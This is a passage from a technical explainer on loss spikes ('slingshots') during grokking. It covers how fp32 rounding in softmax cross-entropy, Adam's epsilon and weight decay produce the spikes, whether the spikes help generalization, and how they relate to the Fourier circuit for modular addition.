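Adam makes the loop fast enough to matter. When gradients are far below ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε, which is 100,000 at the usual settings. With that learning rate, the same formula gives growth of 0.06% per step, so the averages double about every 1,100 steps.

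This growth can't stay exponential under Adam. Once a gradient is well above ε, a weight moves by about η per step however large the gradient becomes, so each weight grows at most linearly. The features can still grow faster because they depend on the product of several layers of growing weights.

Adam's steps do not sum to zero across the rows even when the gradients do, so w̄ can drift without any rounding. The theorem identifies a push that rounding creates, but only experiments can show whether this push dominates under Adam.

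### Why the gradients come back

Inflation alone should not raise the loss. The term w̄ · h̄ is the same for every answer, and adding the same number to all logits leaves every probability unchanged. The loss can spike only if some examples lose part of their margin.

Liu and colleagues argue that this happens because examples move at different speeds. The push along h̄ is proportional to r, so examples closer to a decision boundary, which have a larger r, move faster. The features within each class spread out until they differ from each other about as much as the classes do. Further updates can then separate two class averages while bringing a few outlying examples closer to the boundary. When such an example's margin drops below the threshold, its correct answer suddenly gets a gradient again.

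This is the least secure part of the explanation. The theorem describes an orderly arrangement in which inflation is harmless, but the spike depends on that arrangement breaking down, and they give only a verbal argument for the breakdown. To explain the aftermath, they hypothesize that the large step may disrupt the alignment between the layers, so that weights of the same size produce smaller features and logits.

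### The size of the step

The next link is easier to check with numbers. Liu and colleagues worked through a single weight with η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. They measured an average gradient of about 3 × 10^-9 before a spike. For the returning gradient they used 1.19 × 10^-7, which is 2^-23. Adam's averages become

m = 0.9 × (3 × 10^-9) + 0.1 × (1.19 × 10^-7) = 1.46 × 10^-8

√v = √(0.95 × 9 × 10^-18 + 0.05 × 1.42 × 10^-14) = 2.7 × 10^-8

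and the step is

0.001 × 1.46 × 10^-8 / (2.7 × 10^-8 + 10^-8) ≈ 4 × 10^-4

The paper's formula has ε under the square root, which would give a step of only about 1.5 × 10^-7. The stated result requires the usual form of Adam, with ε outside the root.

The measured updates agree well with this figure. Before the spike, last-layer weights typically moved by about 10^-5 per step. At the spike, the updates clustered tightly around +4 × 10^-4 and −4 × 10^-4, more than 40 times their earlier size. We would expect two narrow clusters if the returning gradient dominates both of Adam's averages, since its size then largely cancels and only its sign remains. Liu and colleagues also tried β₂ = 0.999 and β₂ = 0.9. The same calculation gives steps of about 10 × 10^-4 and 3 × 10^-4 for these values, and they report that the measured updates were consistent with it.

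However, the calculation alone does not explain the fortyfold jump. A steady gradient of 3 × 10^-9 would already produce a step of 2.3 × 10^-4. The measured step was much smaller, which suggests that most weights had gradients well below the average, or gradients that kept changing sign.

The calculation also treats the gradient on one logit as the gradient on a weight. In a batch of 512, a single returning example contributes only 1/512 of its logit gradient, multiplied by the feature that the weight acts on. The feature vectors in these experiments reached a length of about 100, so a typical one of the 128 features is about 9. Roughly 60 examples would therefore have to return together to produce a weight gradient of 1.19 × 10^-7. Perhaps the first few returning examples disturb the network enough to bring back the others.

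A step of 4 × 10^-4 is less than half of Adam's normal full step, so its size alone doesn't explain why the loss returns to the level of random guessing. If all 128 weights in a row moved that far, the logit for a feature vector of length 100 would change by at most 0.45. The rest must come from changes in earlier layers or from further steps. Measurements by Tang and colleagues suggest this is possible. In their division transformer, a typical update before a spike could change a margin by about 1.4. An update 40 times as long in the same direction would change it by more than 50, well above the average margin of 17.

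### Removing one link at a time

Computing only the loss in fp64 removes the spikes, which is the best evidence that they start with rounding error. This result doesn't show that the rounding error causes the spikes through inflation, but Liu and colleagues address that in other experiments.

The most direct one subtracts the average logit gradient from each logit gradient, so that the gradients again add up to zero. In the earlier example with three answers, collapse left gradients of 0, 1.523 × 10^-8 and 1.523 × 10^-8. The projection turns them into −1.015 × 10^-8, 0.508 × 10^-8 and 0.508 × 10^-8. This removes the common drift but keeps the differences between the gradients, so under gradient descent on the logits the margin would grow at the same rate with or without the projection. With the projection in place throughout training, the spikes disappeared.

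This test is harder to interpret under Adam because the projection gives the correct answer a small gradient, which Adam can scale up into a substantial step. The projection also restores only 1/K of the correct answer's true gradient. When Barron and colleagues used it with much smaller values of ε, the margin stalled near 19, whereas it reached 27 or more with an accurate loss.

Batch normalization provides a second test because it subtracts each feature's average over the batch, which removes the average feature vector h̄. Placing it directly before the last layer eliminated the spikes, and training settled at a computed loss of zero. Softmax collapse was therefore not enough to produce spikes without a nonzero h̄. Batch normalization inside the convolutional layers of VGG11 did not eliminate the spikes, probably because later ReLU layers made h̄ nonzero again.

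Layer normalization also rescales the features, but it normalizes each example separately, so all examples can still drift in a common direction. It didn't prevent the spikes and made them start sooner. This contrast suggests that removing the shared average matters more than limiting the size of the features.

To rule out a different rounding error, Liu and colleagues kept every logit within 100 of the largest one, and the spikes continued. This limit prevents the exponentials of very unlikely answers from becoming too small for fp32, which can store numbers down to about 10^-45 at reduced precision.

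Two other experiments fit the explanation but do not distinguish it from an instability caused by curvature. In the first, increasing ε to 10^-5 stops the spikes, as expected under both explanations, because a larger ε limits the steps. In the second, the loss spikes after a switch from Adam to gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. Curvature could also have caused this spike, since gradient descent at that rate is stable only if the curvature is below 2 × 10^-5. At the same rate, a returning gradient of 1.19 × 10^-7 produces a step of 0.012, thirty times Adam's, which may be why the run never recovered.

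The theory can explain why ResNet18 was the only network without spikes. Exponential growth requires r to stay nearly constant. If r instead falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, the averages grow only as a power of t. In ResNet18, r never levelled off, whereas it did in the networks with spikes. This explanation is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues found it after seeing the result, and it rests on one architecture. The theory doesn't predict which networks will keep reducing r.

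Inflation can also occur without a spike. In the VGG11 run with batches of 256, either subtracting w̄ or adding batch normalization before the last layer greatly slowed the late growth.

In the language model, by contrast, higher precision made the logits grow more. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 183 with the loss computed in fp32 and 498 with fp64. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the unequal frequencies of words, which create a large w̄ even without rounding. The features then grow in the same direction as w̄, and rounding partly counteracts this by pushing the two apart. So rapid logit growth alone does not indicate numerical feature inflation.

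### Does vanishing curvature rule out the alternative?

Liu and colleagues also argue that the curvature of the loss is too small late in training to cause the spikes. For each example, the second derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at most

1 − Σqₖ² ≈ 2r

The curvature with respect to the weights is the sum of two terms: this matrix multiplied on both sides by the sensitivity of the logits to the weights, and the prediction errors multiplied by the second derivatives of the logits. Both terms shrink to zero as the fit becomes perfect, provided the network's derivatives stay bounded. At the fp32 threshold, 2r is about 10^-7, whereas the stability limit for gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 is 2,000.

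That limit is wrong for Adam, however. Before Thilak and colleagues' paper, Ma, Wu and E (2020) had derived a much stricter one in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. When the second moment is close to zero, the limit is 2ε/η, or 2 × 10^-5 at the usual settings. Momentum with β₁ = 0.9 raises it to about 3.8 × 10^-4.

Nor do the network's derivatives necessarily stay bounded, since its weights and features keep growing. With features of length 100, the last-layer curvature for a single example at the threshold is roughly

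6 × 10^-8 × 100² = 6 × 10^-4

which is slightly above Adam's limit. Averaging over examples with different correct answers lowers this figure, and including the earlier layers raises it, so the estimate can't establish that training is unstable. But it does mean that small curvature alone doesn't rule out instability.

Ma and colleagues were more cautious on this point than those who built the argument on their work. They wrote that oscillations "may not happen" on a sufficiently flat loss, such as cross-entropy, but all their experiments used squared error.

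The experiment with a narrow network is more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained a network whose hidden layers had only 20 units. In fp32, its loss spiked both early and late in training. In fp64, only the early spikes remained. These occurred while the curvature was still large, as expected at the edge of stability. The same network can thus have two kinds of spikes, and only the late kind depends on rounding.

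The early kind is consistent with earlier work on gradient descent. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the six largest curvatures of a network during training. Each rose and then levelled off, under both cross-entropy and squared error. The vanishing-curvature argument therefore applies only once the network is extremely confident.

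Label smoothing keeps the model from becoming nearly certain, so the logits that minimize the loss are finite and the curvature does not vanish. With a target of 0.9 and ten classes, 1 − Σqₖ² settles at about 0.19 instead of approaching zero. Liu and colleagues found that label smoothing eliminated the rounding spikes but introduced others that did not depend on precision, and they attribute these to curvature. Removing the rounding error therefore does not guarantee training without spikes.

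### A small denominator as common ground

All three explanations depend on Adam dividing by a very small number when larger gradients arrive. In the account by Bai and colleagues, an oscillation creates those gradients. In the rounding account, they return because some margins fall below the threshold. In the hinge-loss explanation from *the slingshot helps with learning*, which involves no softmax, weight decay brings them back.

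Slingshots also occurred with β₁ and β₂ both set to zero, though, so they don't require the second moment to lag behind the gradient. The account by Bai and colleagues can't explain these cases. Rounding could, because it can make the gradient itself jump. If a weight's gradient rises from 10^-10 to 1.19 × 10^-7, its step rises from 1% to 92% of the learning rate, even without a decayed average. Nobody has tested this explanation by checking whether higher precision removes the spikes at those settings.

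The explanations also agree that a spike ends because large gradients raise the second moment, which shortens the steps. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) adds that shorter steps let Adam remain stable in regions of higher curvature than before. It also attributes the effect of a large ε to the second moment never dominating the denominator. These points apply whether rounding or curvature started the spike.

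The decaying denominator explains why a returning gradient does so much damage, but not why the gradient returns. For the late spikes under cross-entropy, the precision experiments suggest that rounding brings it back.

### Spikes under weight decay

Weight decay can stop the margins too late to prevent spikes, contrary to what Liu and colleagues expect. Barron and colleagues derived the stopping point from AdamW's update rule. When the weights no longer change, m equals the gradient g and √v equals its size, so the two terms of the update must cancel:

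g / (|g| + ε) + λθ = 0

The learning rate and both decay rates drop out. If g is much smaller than ε, the equation gives |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. Since gradients shrink like exp(−Δ), the margin settles at about

Δ ≈ log(1/ε)

plus a correction that depends on λ and the size of the weights. To test this formula, Barron and colleagues varied ε in their runs on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1. With the repaired loss, the margins followed the formula closely:

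| ε | log(1/ε) | Final margin, repaired loss in fp32 | Final margin, standard loss in fp32 | Final margin, standard loss in fp64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| 10^-12 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 15.1 | 27.4 |
| 10^-16 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 12.7 | 30.1 |

In fp32, the standard loss never reaches the balance point, because even the lowest balance point is above the threshold of 16.6. In fp64, the threshold is 36.7, and the standard loss works until ε is lowered to 10^-16, where the predicted margin is 36.8 and training breaks down too. Because this margin is only just above the threshold, the breakdown is strong evidence that the threshold is the cause. It also shows that fp64 raises the threshold but does not remove it.

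The cycle Barron and colleagues describe does not need feature inflation. Once all examples are past the threshold, either weight decay or the remaining gradients on the wrong answers pull a few examples back below it, and the gradients of those examples return. Spikes may therefore arise mainly through inflation when nothing else shrinks the margins, with weight decay as an alternative cause.

At the default ε, stronger weight decay could bring the balance point below the fp32 threshold, because a tenfold increase in λ would lower the margin by about log 10, or 2.3, if the weights stayed the same size. Without weight decay there is no balance point, and in the runs by Barron and colleagues with λ = 0, the margins kept rising past log(1/ε). So without decay, a larger ε can slow the approach to the threshold and soften the returning gradients, but it doesn't stop the margins from rising.

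## Do the spikes help or harm generalization?

Correcting the rounding error removes the spikes without changing Adam's ε, which the original ε sweep could not do. But so far, researchers have reported test accuracy for the corrected loss mainly with weight decay or on tasks other than modular division. Their results conflict with the original claim, since accuracy rose at the spikes on division but fell in the experiments by Barron and colleagues.

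### Accuracy that rises in steps

The best evidence that the spikes help generalization is still Liu and colleagues' division run, where test accuracy rose in steps, one at each spike, until it reached 100%. These gains lasted even though each spike raised the training loss to about the level of random guessing, which might be expected to erase what the network had learned about the unseen equations.

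Liu and colleagues interpret each spike as an implicit perturbation that moves the network away from its current low-loss state, after which training resumes in a different part of the loss landscape. They suggest this may lead to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that flatter solutions generalize better. The accuracy curve is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

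Computing the loss in fp64 removed the spikes, but the paper reports no test accuracy for those runs, so we don't know whether the network still generalized on the division task without them.

### Single spikes on sparse parity

The forum post on sparse parity includes a comparison that the division runs lack. Its author trained 100 networks with cross-entropy and measured the test loss before and after each slingshot. A slingshot began when the training loss rose above 0.1 after dropping below 0.01, and it ended when the loss fell below 0.01 again. The author also measured quiet intervals of the same length, and went back to points just before a slingshot to move the weights in a random direction by the same distance the slingshot had moved them.

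| Interval | Median log ratio of test loss, after to before | Change in test loss, if the logarithm is natural |
|---|---|---|
| With a slingshot | −0.438 | −35% |
| Without a slingshot | −0.039 | −4% |
| With a random jump | −0.369 | −31% |

Slingshots differ statistically significantly from quiet intervals but not from random jumps. The author saw preliminary signs that slingshots work better than random jumps, but the results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, that a jump of that size helps in almost any direction.

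This is the most direct measurement of what a single spike does, but the author matched the quiet intervals only for length and does not mention matching them for the stage of training. Once a network has generalized, it has little test loss left to remove, so quiet intervals from that stage would make the slingshots look better by comparison. The author also trained the networks with AdamW's default weight decay, so the results don't show what spikes do without regularization.

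Test loss can also fall without any improvement in the answers. If a network answers a yes-or-no question incorrectly and the wrong logit exceeds the right one by 10, the loss is log(1 + e^10), or about 10. If a spike then halves the logits, the loss drops to about 5, but the answer is still wrong. Liu and colleagues found that logits shrink after a spike on their tasks, so part of the 35%, and of the 31% after random jumps, could come from lower confidence. Test accuracy would have shown whether the answers improved.

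A second measurement, the local learning coefficient, estimates how complex a network's solution is near its current weights without using test data. Consider the volume of nearby weights whose training loss is within a small amount δ of the current loss. As δ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of δ, and the coefficient is that power. For a simple bowl-shaped loss with d weights, the coefficient is d/2. Directions in which the weights can move without affecting the loss lower the coefficient, so a low value means that many different settings of the weights work equally well.

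The coefficient tended to fall after a slingshot. In the example run, both the coefficient and the test loss were high before the slingshot and low right after it, as one would expect if the network had replaced a complicated memorized solution with a simpler general one. When the author repeated a run from the same seed with the resets that shrink the spikes, it ended with a higher test loss and a higher coefficient. This experiment intervened on the spikes, and its result favours the view that they help. But the evidence comes from individual runs, and the resets also disturb training in other ways.

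### When a spike destroys accuracy

Barron and colleagues found the opposite on two other tasks, a² + b² and a³ + b modulo 97. They trained two-layer fully connected networks without weight decay or layer normalization. On a² + b², the standard and repaired losses gave nearly the same curve until test accuracy reached 61%. Then, around step 1,250, the margin under the standard loss hit the fp32 threshold, and a single spike cut test accuracy to 23%. With the repaired loss, the network passed the threshold smoothly and reached 85% test accuracy. On a³ + b, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%.

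This is strong evidence that a spike can harm generalization, since the two runs differ only in how they calculate the loss. The comparison also includes a network that generalizes well above chance without regularization or spikes, which counts against the claim that generalization requires spikes.

However, Barron and colleagues set ε to 10^-16 in these runs, far below the default of 10^-8. When ε is this small, even tiny gradients that return after a collapse can move the weights by almost a full step. A spike at the default ε might do less damage.

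The network also already got most of the test questions right when the spike came, while the network in the original division run was still close to chance when its cycles began. A spike could easily ruin a partly formed general solution and still help a network that has only memorized. Liu and colleagues' staircase limits this explanation, though, because the later spikes in that run hit a network that had already started to generalize, and accuracy still went up.

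The damage was milder with weight decay. On addition modulo 31, with λ = 1 and the default ε, test accuracy averaged 94% with the standard loss and 100% with the repaired one. The repaired loss also led to faster grokking on all five seeds. The test set is half of the 961-entry addition table, so the six-point gap amounts to fewer than 30 wrong answers.

### Accuracy under different losses and number formats

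Barron and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with several losses, three number formats and three values of ε. Each run trained a one-layer transformer without layer normalization for 10,000 passes through the data. The figures are average test accuracies in percent, with the spread across three to five seeds:

| Loss | Format | ε = 10^-8 | ε = 10^-12 | ε = 10^-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
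| Repaired | bf16 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 98.9 ± 2.4 |
| Repaired | fp32 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 99.0 ± 2.3 |
| Repaired | fp64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 1.1 | 99.0 ± 2.0 |
| Standard | bf16 | 93.3 ± 7.4 | 94.9 ± 4.9 | 94.2 ± 8.3 |
| Standard | fp32 | 94.3 ± 5.4 | 96.4 ± 5.1 | 96.5 ± 4.3 |
| Standard | fp64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 97.2 ± 3.2 |
| Zero-sum projection | fp32 | 97.9 ± 3.2 | 48.9 ± 2.6 | 49.3 ± 2.5 |
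| StableMax | fp32 | 97.3 ± 4.7 | 95.6 ± 2.0 | 97.3 ± 4.3 |
| StableMax | fp64 | 97.4 ± 4.2 | 96.7 ± 5.3 | 95.6 ± 2.7 |

The repaired loss works in every format, and the standard loss does equally well in fp64 until ε is so small that the margins reach the fp64 threshold. Repairing the loss and using fp64 both remove the rounding error and lead to the same accuracy, so that accuracy is unlikely to come from a side effect of the repair.

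But the table doesn't show that the spikes themselves cause the lower accuracy. At the default ε, Barron and colleagues describe the standard loss as spiking repeatedly in fp32 and stalling in bf16, with the margin stuck near 5.5. Yet accuracy is about the same in both formats, 94.3% in fp32 and 93.3% in bf16. So the missing gradients may account for much of the drop in accuracy, with or without spikes. StableMax, Prieto and colleagues' replacement for the softmax, has no threshold at these margins, but its accuracy still falls a few points short. With so few seeds and such wide spreads, gaps of two or three points mean little.

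Liu and colleagues used a zero-sum projection to eliminate the spikes. At ε = 10^-12, the network reaches 48.9% accuracy with the projection and 96.4% with the standard loss, which produces spikes. The projection probably lowers accuracy because it leaves only a weak gradient on the correct answer. A network that is short of useful gradients can therefore do much worse without spikes than with them. The spikes may help by repeatedly returning the network to a state where its gradients are useful, as Prieto and colleagues guessed. However, the projection changes the gradients throughout the collapsed stage, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

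At ε = 10^-12, Barron and colleagues also compared the losses on addition modulo 31 and 113 with λ = 1, and on the two polynomial tasks with λ = 0.2. The standard loss in fp32 spiked on all four tasks once it reached the threshold. The repaired loss matched the standard loss in fp64 and reached 100% test accuracy on every task, so none of these networks needed rounding spikes to generalize with moderate weight decay.

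### Smaller spikes without a longer delay

If spikes speed up grokking, making them smaller should slow it down. In *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, Itin (2026) tested this on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The task was addition modulo 113, with 30% of the table used for training. Itin compared five variants of Adam, each with and without weight decay, on three seeds.

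Two of the variants were meant to limit large updates. One clips the gradient to a maximum length of 1. The other, called the cubic map, shortens a step when Adam's average gradient is large compared with a reference size fixed early in training. It halves the step when the average is twice the reference size and cuts it to a third when the average is six times that size.

With weight decay, all 15 runs grokked, after 11,400 to 21,900 steps. Clipping and the stronger setting of the cubic map reduced the median of the largest loss after memorization from 0.57 to 0.14 and 0.13, respectively. The median time to grok was 14,600 steps under ordinary AdamW, 18,400 with clipping and 15,600 with the map. These differences are within the range of AdamW's three seeds. Across all 15 runs, larger spikes before grokking were, if anything, associated with later grokking (rank correlation 0.50, p = 0.06).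 Itin points out that part of this correlation is automatic, because a run that takes longer to grok has more time to produce a large spike.

Without weight decay, no run grokked within 50,000 steps, and test accuracy never got above 27%. Some of these runs had enormous spikes, including one in which the training loss reached 546, more than a hundred times the loss from random guessing. Large spikes are therefore not enough to produce grokking in this setting. These results don't refute Thilak and colleagues, because their division network trained on half the table and began to improve only after about 100,000 steps, twice the length of Itin's runs.

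### An accidental learning-rate decay

Spikes help on division and do harm elsewhere, and Barron and colleagues propose that the difference depends on how the network controls the size of its weights. They argue that Thilak and colleagues' networks applied layer normalization before the output layer and used no weight decay. In such a network, they argue, each spike acts as an accidental learning-rate decay.

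Because layer normalization rescales the features, doubling the weights in front of it changes nothing further on. Only the direction of those weights matters. A step of length s at right angles to a weight vector of length ‖θ‖ turns it by an angle of roughly

s / ‖θ‖

If the vector has length 10, a step of 0.1 turns it by about 0.57 degrees. At length 20, the same step turns it by 0.29 degrees, so the network changes half as fast at the same learning rate.

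Large steps also make the vector longer. Since scaling the weights doesn't affect the loss, the gradient has no component along them, and a gradient descent step goes off at a right angle. By Pythagoras, the new length is

√(‖θ‖² + s²)

If the weight vector has length 10, a step of 0.1 at right angles to it increases the length to 10.0005, while a step of 4 increases it to about 10.8. Adam rescales each coordinate, so its steps aren't exactly at right angles, but they tend to lengthen the weights in a similar way. A spike therefore leaves the weights longer, and later steps of the same size turn them less. Without weight decay, nothing shrinks them again.

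Practitioners lower the learning rate late in training because shorter steps let a network settle, and accuracy often jumps when they do. If spikes enlarge the weights of a network with layer normalization, its effective steps also become shorter, which could explain repeated jumps in accuracy after spikes. With weight decay, the weights shrink back, so a spike only disrupts training. Without layer normalization, larger weights change the logits directly and don't shorten the effective steps in this way.

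*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) supports the part about step size with the opposite case, in which weights shrink. In normalized networks, strong weight decay can shrink the weights so far that the effective steps become too long and the loss spikes. The paper links these spikes to the falling norms of weights whose scale doesn't affect the network's output. This confirms that weight length can act as a hidden learning rate, but the paper doesn't address whether longer weights after a slingshot help a network generalize.

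That step remains untested. Barron and colleagues show results with weight decay and results with neither weight decay nor layer normalization, but none with layer normalization and no weight decay, which is the case they are explaining. The last-layer norm that Thilak and colleagues tracked doesn't test it either, because those weights come after the normalization and their size affects the logits.

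Liu and colleagues' staircase also fits the proposal badly. They say they turned off layer normalization in their main unregularized runs on modular arithmetic. If the staircase came from one of those runs, spikes accompanied lasting gains in a network where the proposed mechanism can't work. This is uncertain because the staircase took 500,000 steps and their listed settings specify 100,000, so that run must have differed from those settings in at least one respect.

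### What the rival explanations predict

The perturbation view is that a spike helps by moving the network out of a poor region. The random jumps on sparse parity fit this view well, and so does the damage on a² + b², where the network was already in a fairly good region. If the view is right, a network trained on division without rounding errors should stay stuck for much longer, and occasional random jumps should free it.

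Thilak and colleagues lean towards the view that the spikes help through implicit regularization, by stopping the weight norm from growing. Later work suggests that the size of the logits matters more than the size of the weights. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, trained small networks on modular addition with weight decay and rescaled the weights after every step to hold their total norm at a chosen value. Raising that value by 15% made grokking take about 3.4 times as long. Truong then kept the norm at the higher value but divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which returned them to their earlier size. This removed 83% of the extra delay in one set of runs and 89% in another.

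This makes the regularization view more plausible, since a spike leaves the weights large but shrinks the logits. However, a spike shrinks them only temporarily, whereas in Truong's experiments the logits stayed under control throughout training. If the regularization view is right, a corrected division network would generalize late, if at all, because its logits would keep growing. Any steady limit on the logits should also work as well as the spikes.

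Truong also reports a case where rounding seems to help. With the norm held at an extreme value, networks grokked after about 25,000 steps in fp32 but not within 60,000 in fp64. Rounding causes spikes but also changes the gradients between them, so this result can't be attributed to the spikes alone.

Prieto and colleagues guess that spikes restore erased gradients. If so, the opposite prediction follows for division, and the corrected network should generalize without spikes, probably sooner. If the learning-rate view is right, the corrected network should do worse than the spiking one at a constant learning rate but catch up if the learning rate is lowered on a schedule.

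| Explanation | Division with only the rounding corrected | What should replace the spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from a poor region | Much later generalization, or none | Random jumps of similar size |
| Implicit regularization | Late generalization, or none | A limit on the logits |
| Restored gradients | Generalization without spikes, probably sooner | Nothing further |
| Accidental learning-rate decay | Worse generalization at a constant learning rate | A falling learning rate |

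### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would separate these explanations. It would repeat Thilak and colleagues' division run with the loss computed accurately and every other setting unchanged. Both versions would have to run on several seeds until the original reached 100% test accuracy, which may take 500,000 steps or more.

Several experiments come close to a direct test. Liu and colleagues don't report test accuracy for their fp64 runs. Barron and colleagues' unregularized runs use other tasks, a different network and a much smaller ε. Prieto and colleagues found that fp64 let unregularized networks generalize further on modular addition, except when they trained on 40% of the table. This result favours the restored-gradients explanation, but they used fully connected networks and didn't set out to compare runs with and without slingshots.

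The result of the missing test could still be ambiguous, because Adam's steps eventually shrink even with the corrected loss. At a margin of 23, the true gradient on the correct logit is about 10^-10, and at the default ε a steady gradient of that size gives about 1% of a full step. A corrected network could therefore fail to generalize because its weights had almost stopped changing, the same problem that spoiled the ε sweep. A spiking network avoids this because each spike brings back larger gradients. If the corrected run stalled, a second run with ε = 10^-16 would help, since a weight with the same gradient as the correct logit would still take almost full steps until the margin reached about 37.

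A shorter version could test one spike at a time. Researchers could save a division network and its optimizer state shortly before a spike, continue one copy with the standard loss and another with the repaired loss, and compare their test accuracies after the first recovers from the spike. A third copy could take a random jump of the same size. Truong used a similar design to study weight norms, starting four copies from one saved state so that differences between them couldn't come from their earlier training.

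Prieto and colleagues found that a simple rewrite of PyTorch's log-softmax function let networks keep learning after the computed loss had reached exactly zero, and these networks did better on grokking tasks than those using the official version. Two implementations of ordinary fp32 cross-entropy can therefore train networks differently in the stage that matters here. A fair comparison would record the gradients on the logits in both versions to confirm that they agree until rounding affects them.

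## Slingshots and the Fourier circuit: rivals or complements

If the spikes help a network trained on division generalize, they must help it reach weights that compute the right answers. Nanda and colleagues worked out how such weights perform addition modulo 113. In their account of grokking, which doesn't involve loss spikes, a Fourier circuit grows gradually under weight decay, and test performance jumps when the memorized answers fade. Whether this account competes with the slingshot account depends on what each explains.

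### Addition by rotation

The main network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden units. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. Every step used all of these training pairs, so one epoch (a pass through the training data) was one step. The optimizer was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1.

The trained network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where

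w = 2πk / 113

Adding 113 to a number adds exactly k full turns, so the angle stays the same, just as the number does in arithmetic modulo 113. The first weights in the network store the cosine and sine of each angle. The attention heads and hidden units then add the two angles with the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

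For example, 50 + 70 = 120, which wraps round to 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. Their cosines are 0.341 and −0.468, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.884. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of about 0.67 and a sine of about −0.74, which correspond to 312.2°, the angle of the number 7.

To score a possible answer c, the network uses one more identity:

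cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The output weights only need to contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each possible answer c. The result is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other answer.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer 7, which scores 1. The network therefore added up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the answer 15 scores −0.990. With equal weights on all five, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer 15 gets about 1.4.

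Nanda and colleagues checked this description by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the directions through which the hidden units pass those frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing. Networks trained from four other seeds used the same method with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

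### The circuit forms before accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies of the final network to define two progress measures for earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to answer on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when the key frequencies are removed. It is low while the network answers from memory and rises as those answers come to depend on the circuit.

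| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The network builds most of the circuit before its test loss improves. The memorized part still adds noise to the logits, and test performance jumps only when that noise goes away. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops sharply during cleanup, which is why Nanda and colleagues attribute both phases to weight decay.

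*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same phases for group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition and the composition of permutations. In that paper, the circuit formed between epochs 2,200 and 87,000, and the test loss dropped only afterward.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the memorizing stage differently. In its account, a network that has just fitted its training data already contains a noisy version of the Fourier solution, with many frequencies growing at different speeds in each hidden unit. Weight decay then prunes all but the strongest. If this is right, the network comes to generalize more by removing weaker frequencies than by building a new circuit, so a disturbance such as a slingshot would have less to change.

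### Why weight decay would prefer the circuit

Memorization and the Fourier circuit both fit the training data, so the training loss alone does little to move the network from the first to the second. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the circuit replaces memorization because it is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits from a smaller weight norm.

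The simplest model Varma and colleagues use contains a memorizing circuit of norm 2 and a general one of norm 1 that produce equally large logits. Weight decay acts like a penalty on the squared norm, so the penalty on the memorizing circuit is four times as large. Shifting logit production from the memorizing circuit to the general one lowers the total penalty without making the training answers worse. Generalization is delayed because the network learns the general circuit more slowly. Test loss never fell when they made the general circuit the less efficient one, and the delay disappeared when both circuits learned equally fast.

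The amount of training data matters because each new example takes extra weight to memorize, whereas a general rule covers it without any. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which forces them to memorize, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the Fourier circuit. Only the memorizing networks needed more weight to produce logits of a given size as the dataset grew.

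The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. Below some critical amount of data, memorizing should be more efficient than generalizing, so a network that has already generalized should stop generalizing if it continues training on a small enough subset. Varma and colleagues observed this effect and called it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the critical amount of data hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. This is strong evidence for the efficiency theory, because the slingshot account gives no reason to expect ungrokking.

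However, efficiency doesn't fully determine where a network ends up, because its starting weights also matter. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% test accuracy, while networks that started from a general solution still had that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. A loss spike moves the weights, so it could also affect where the network ends up.

### Stronger decay, faster grokking

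If weight decay drives the switch, its strength should control the speed. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking took about 20,000 epochs with λ = 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 with λ = 1 and 3,000 with λ = 3. (Their text attaches the first and last times to the opposite settings, which contradicts their own conclusion that weaker decay slows grokking.)

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) gives a cleaner series for a fully connected network trained with cross-entropy at a learning rate of 0.01, with five seeds per setting:

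| λ | Seeds that grokked | Average steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
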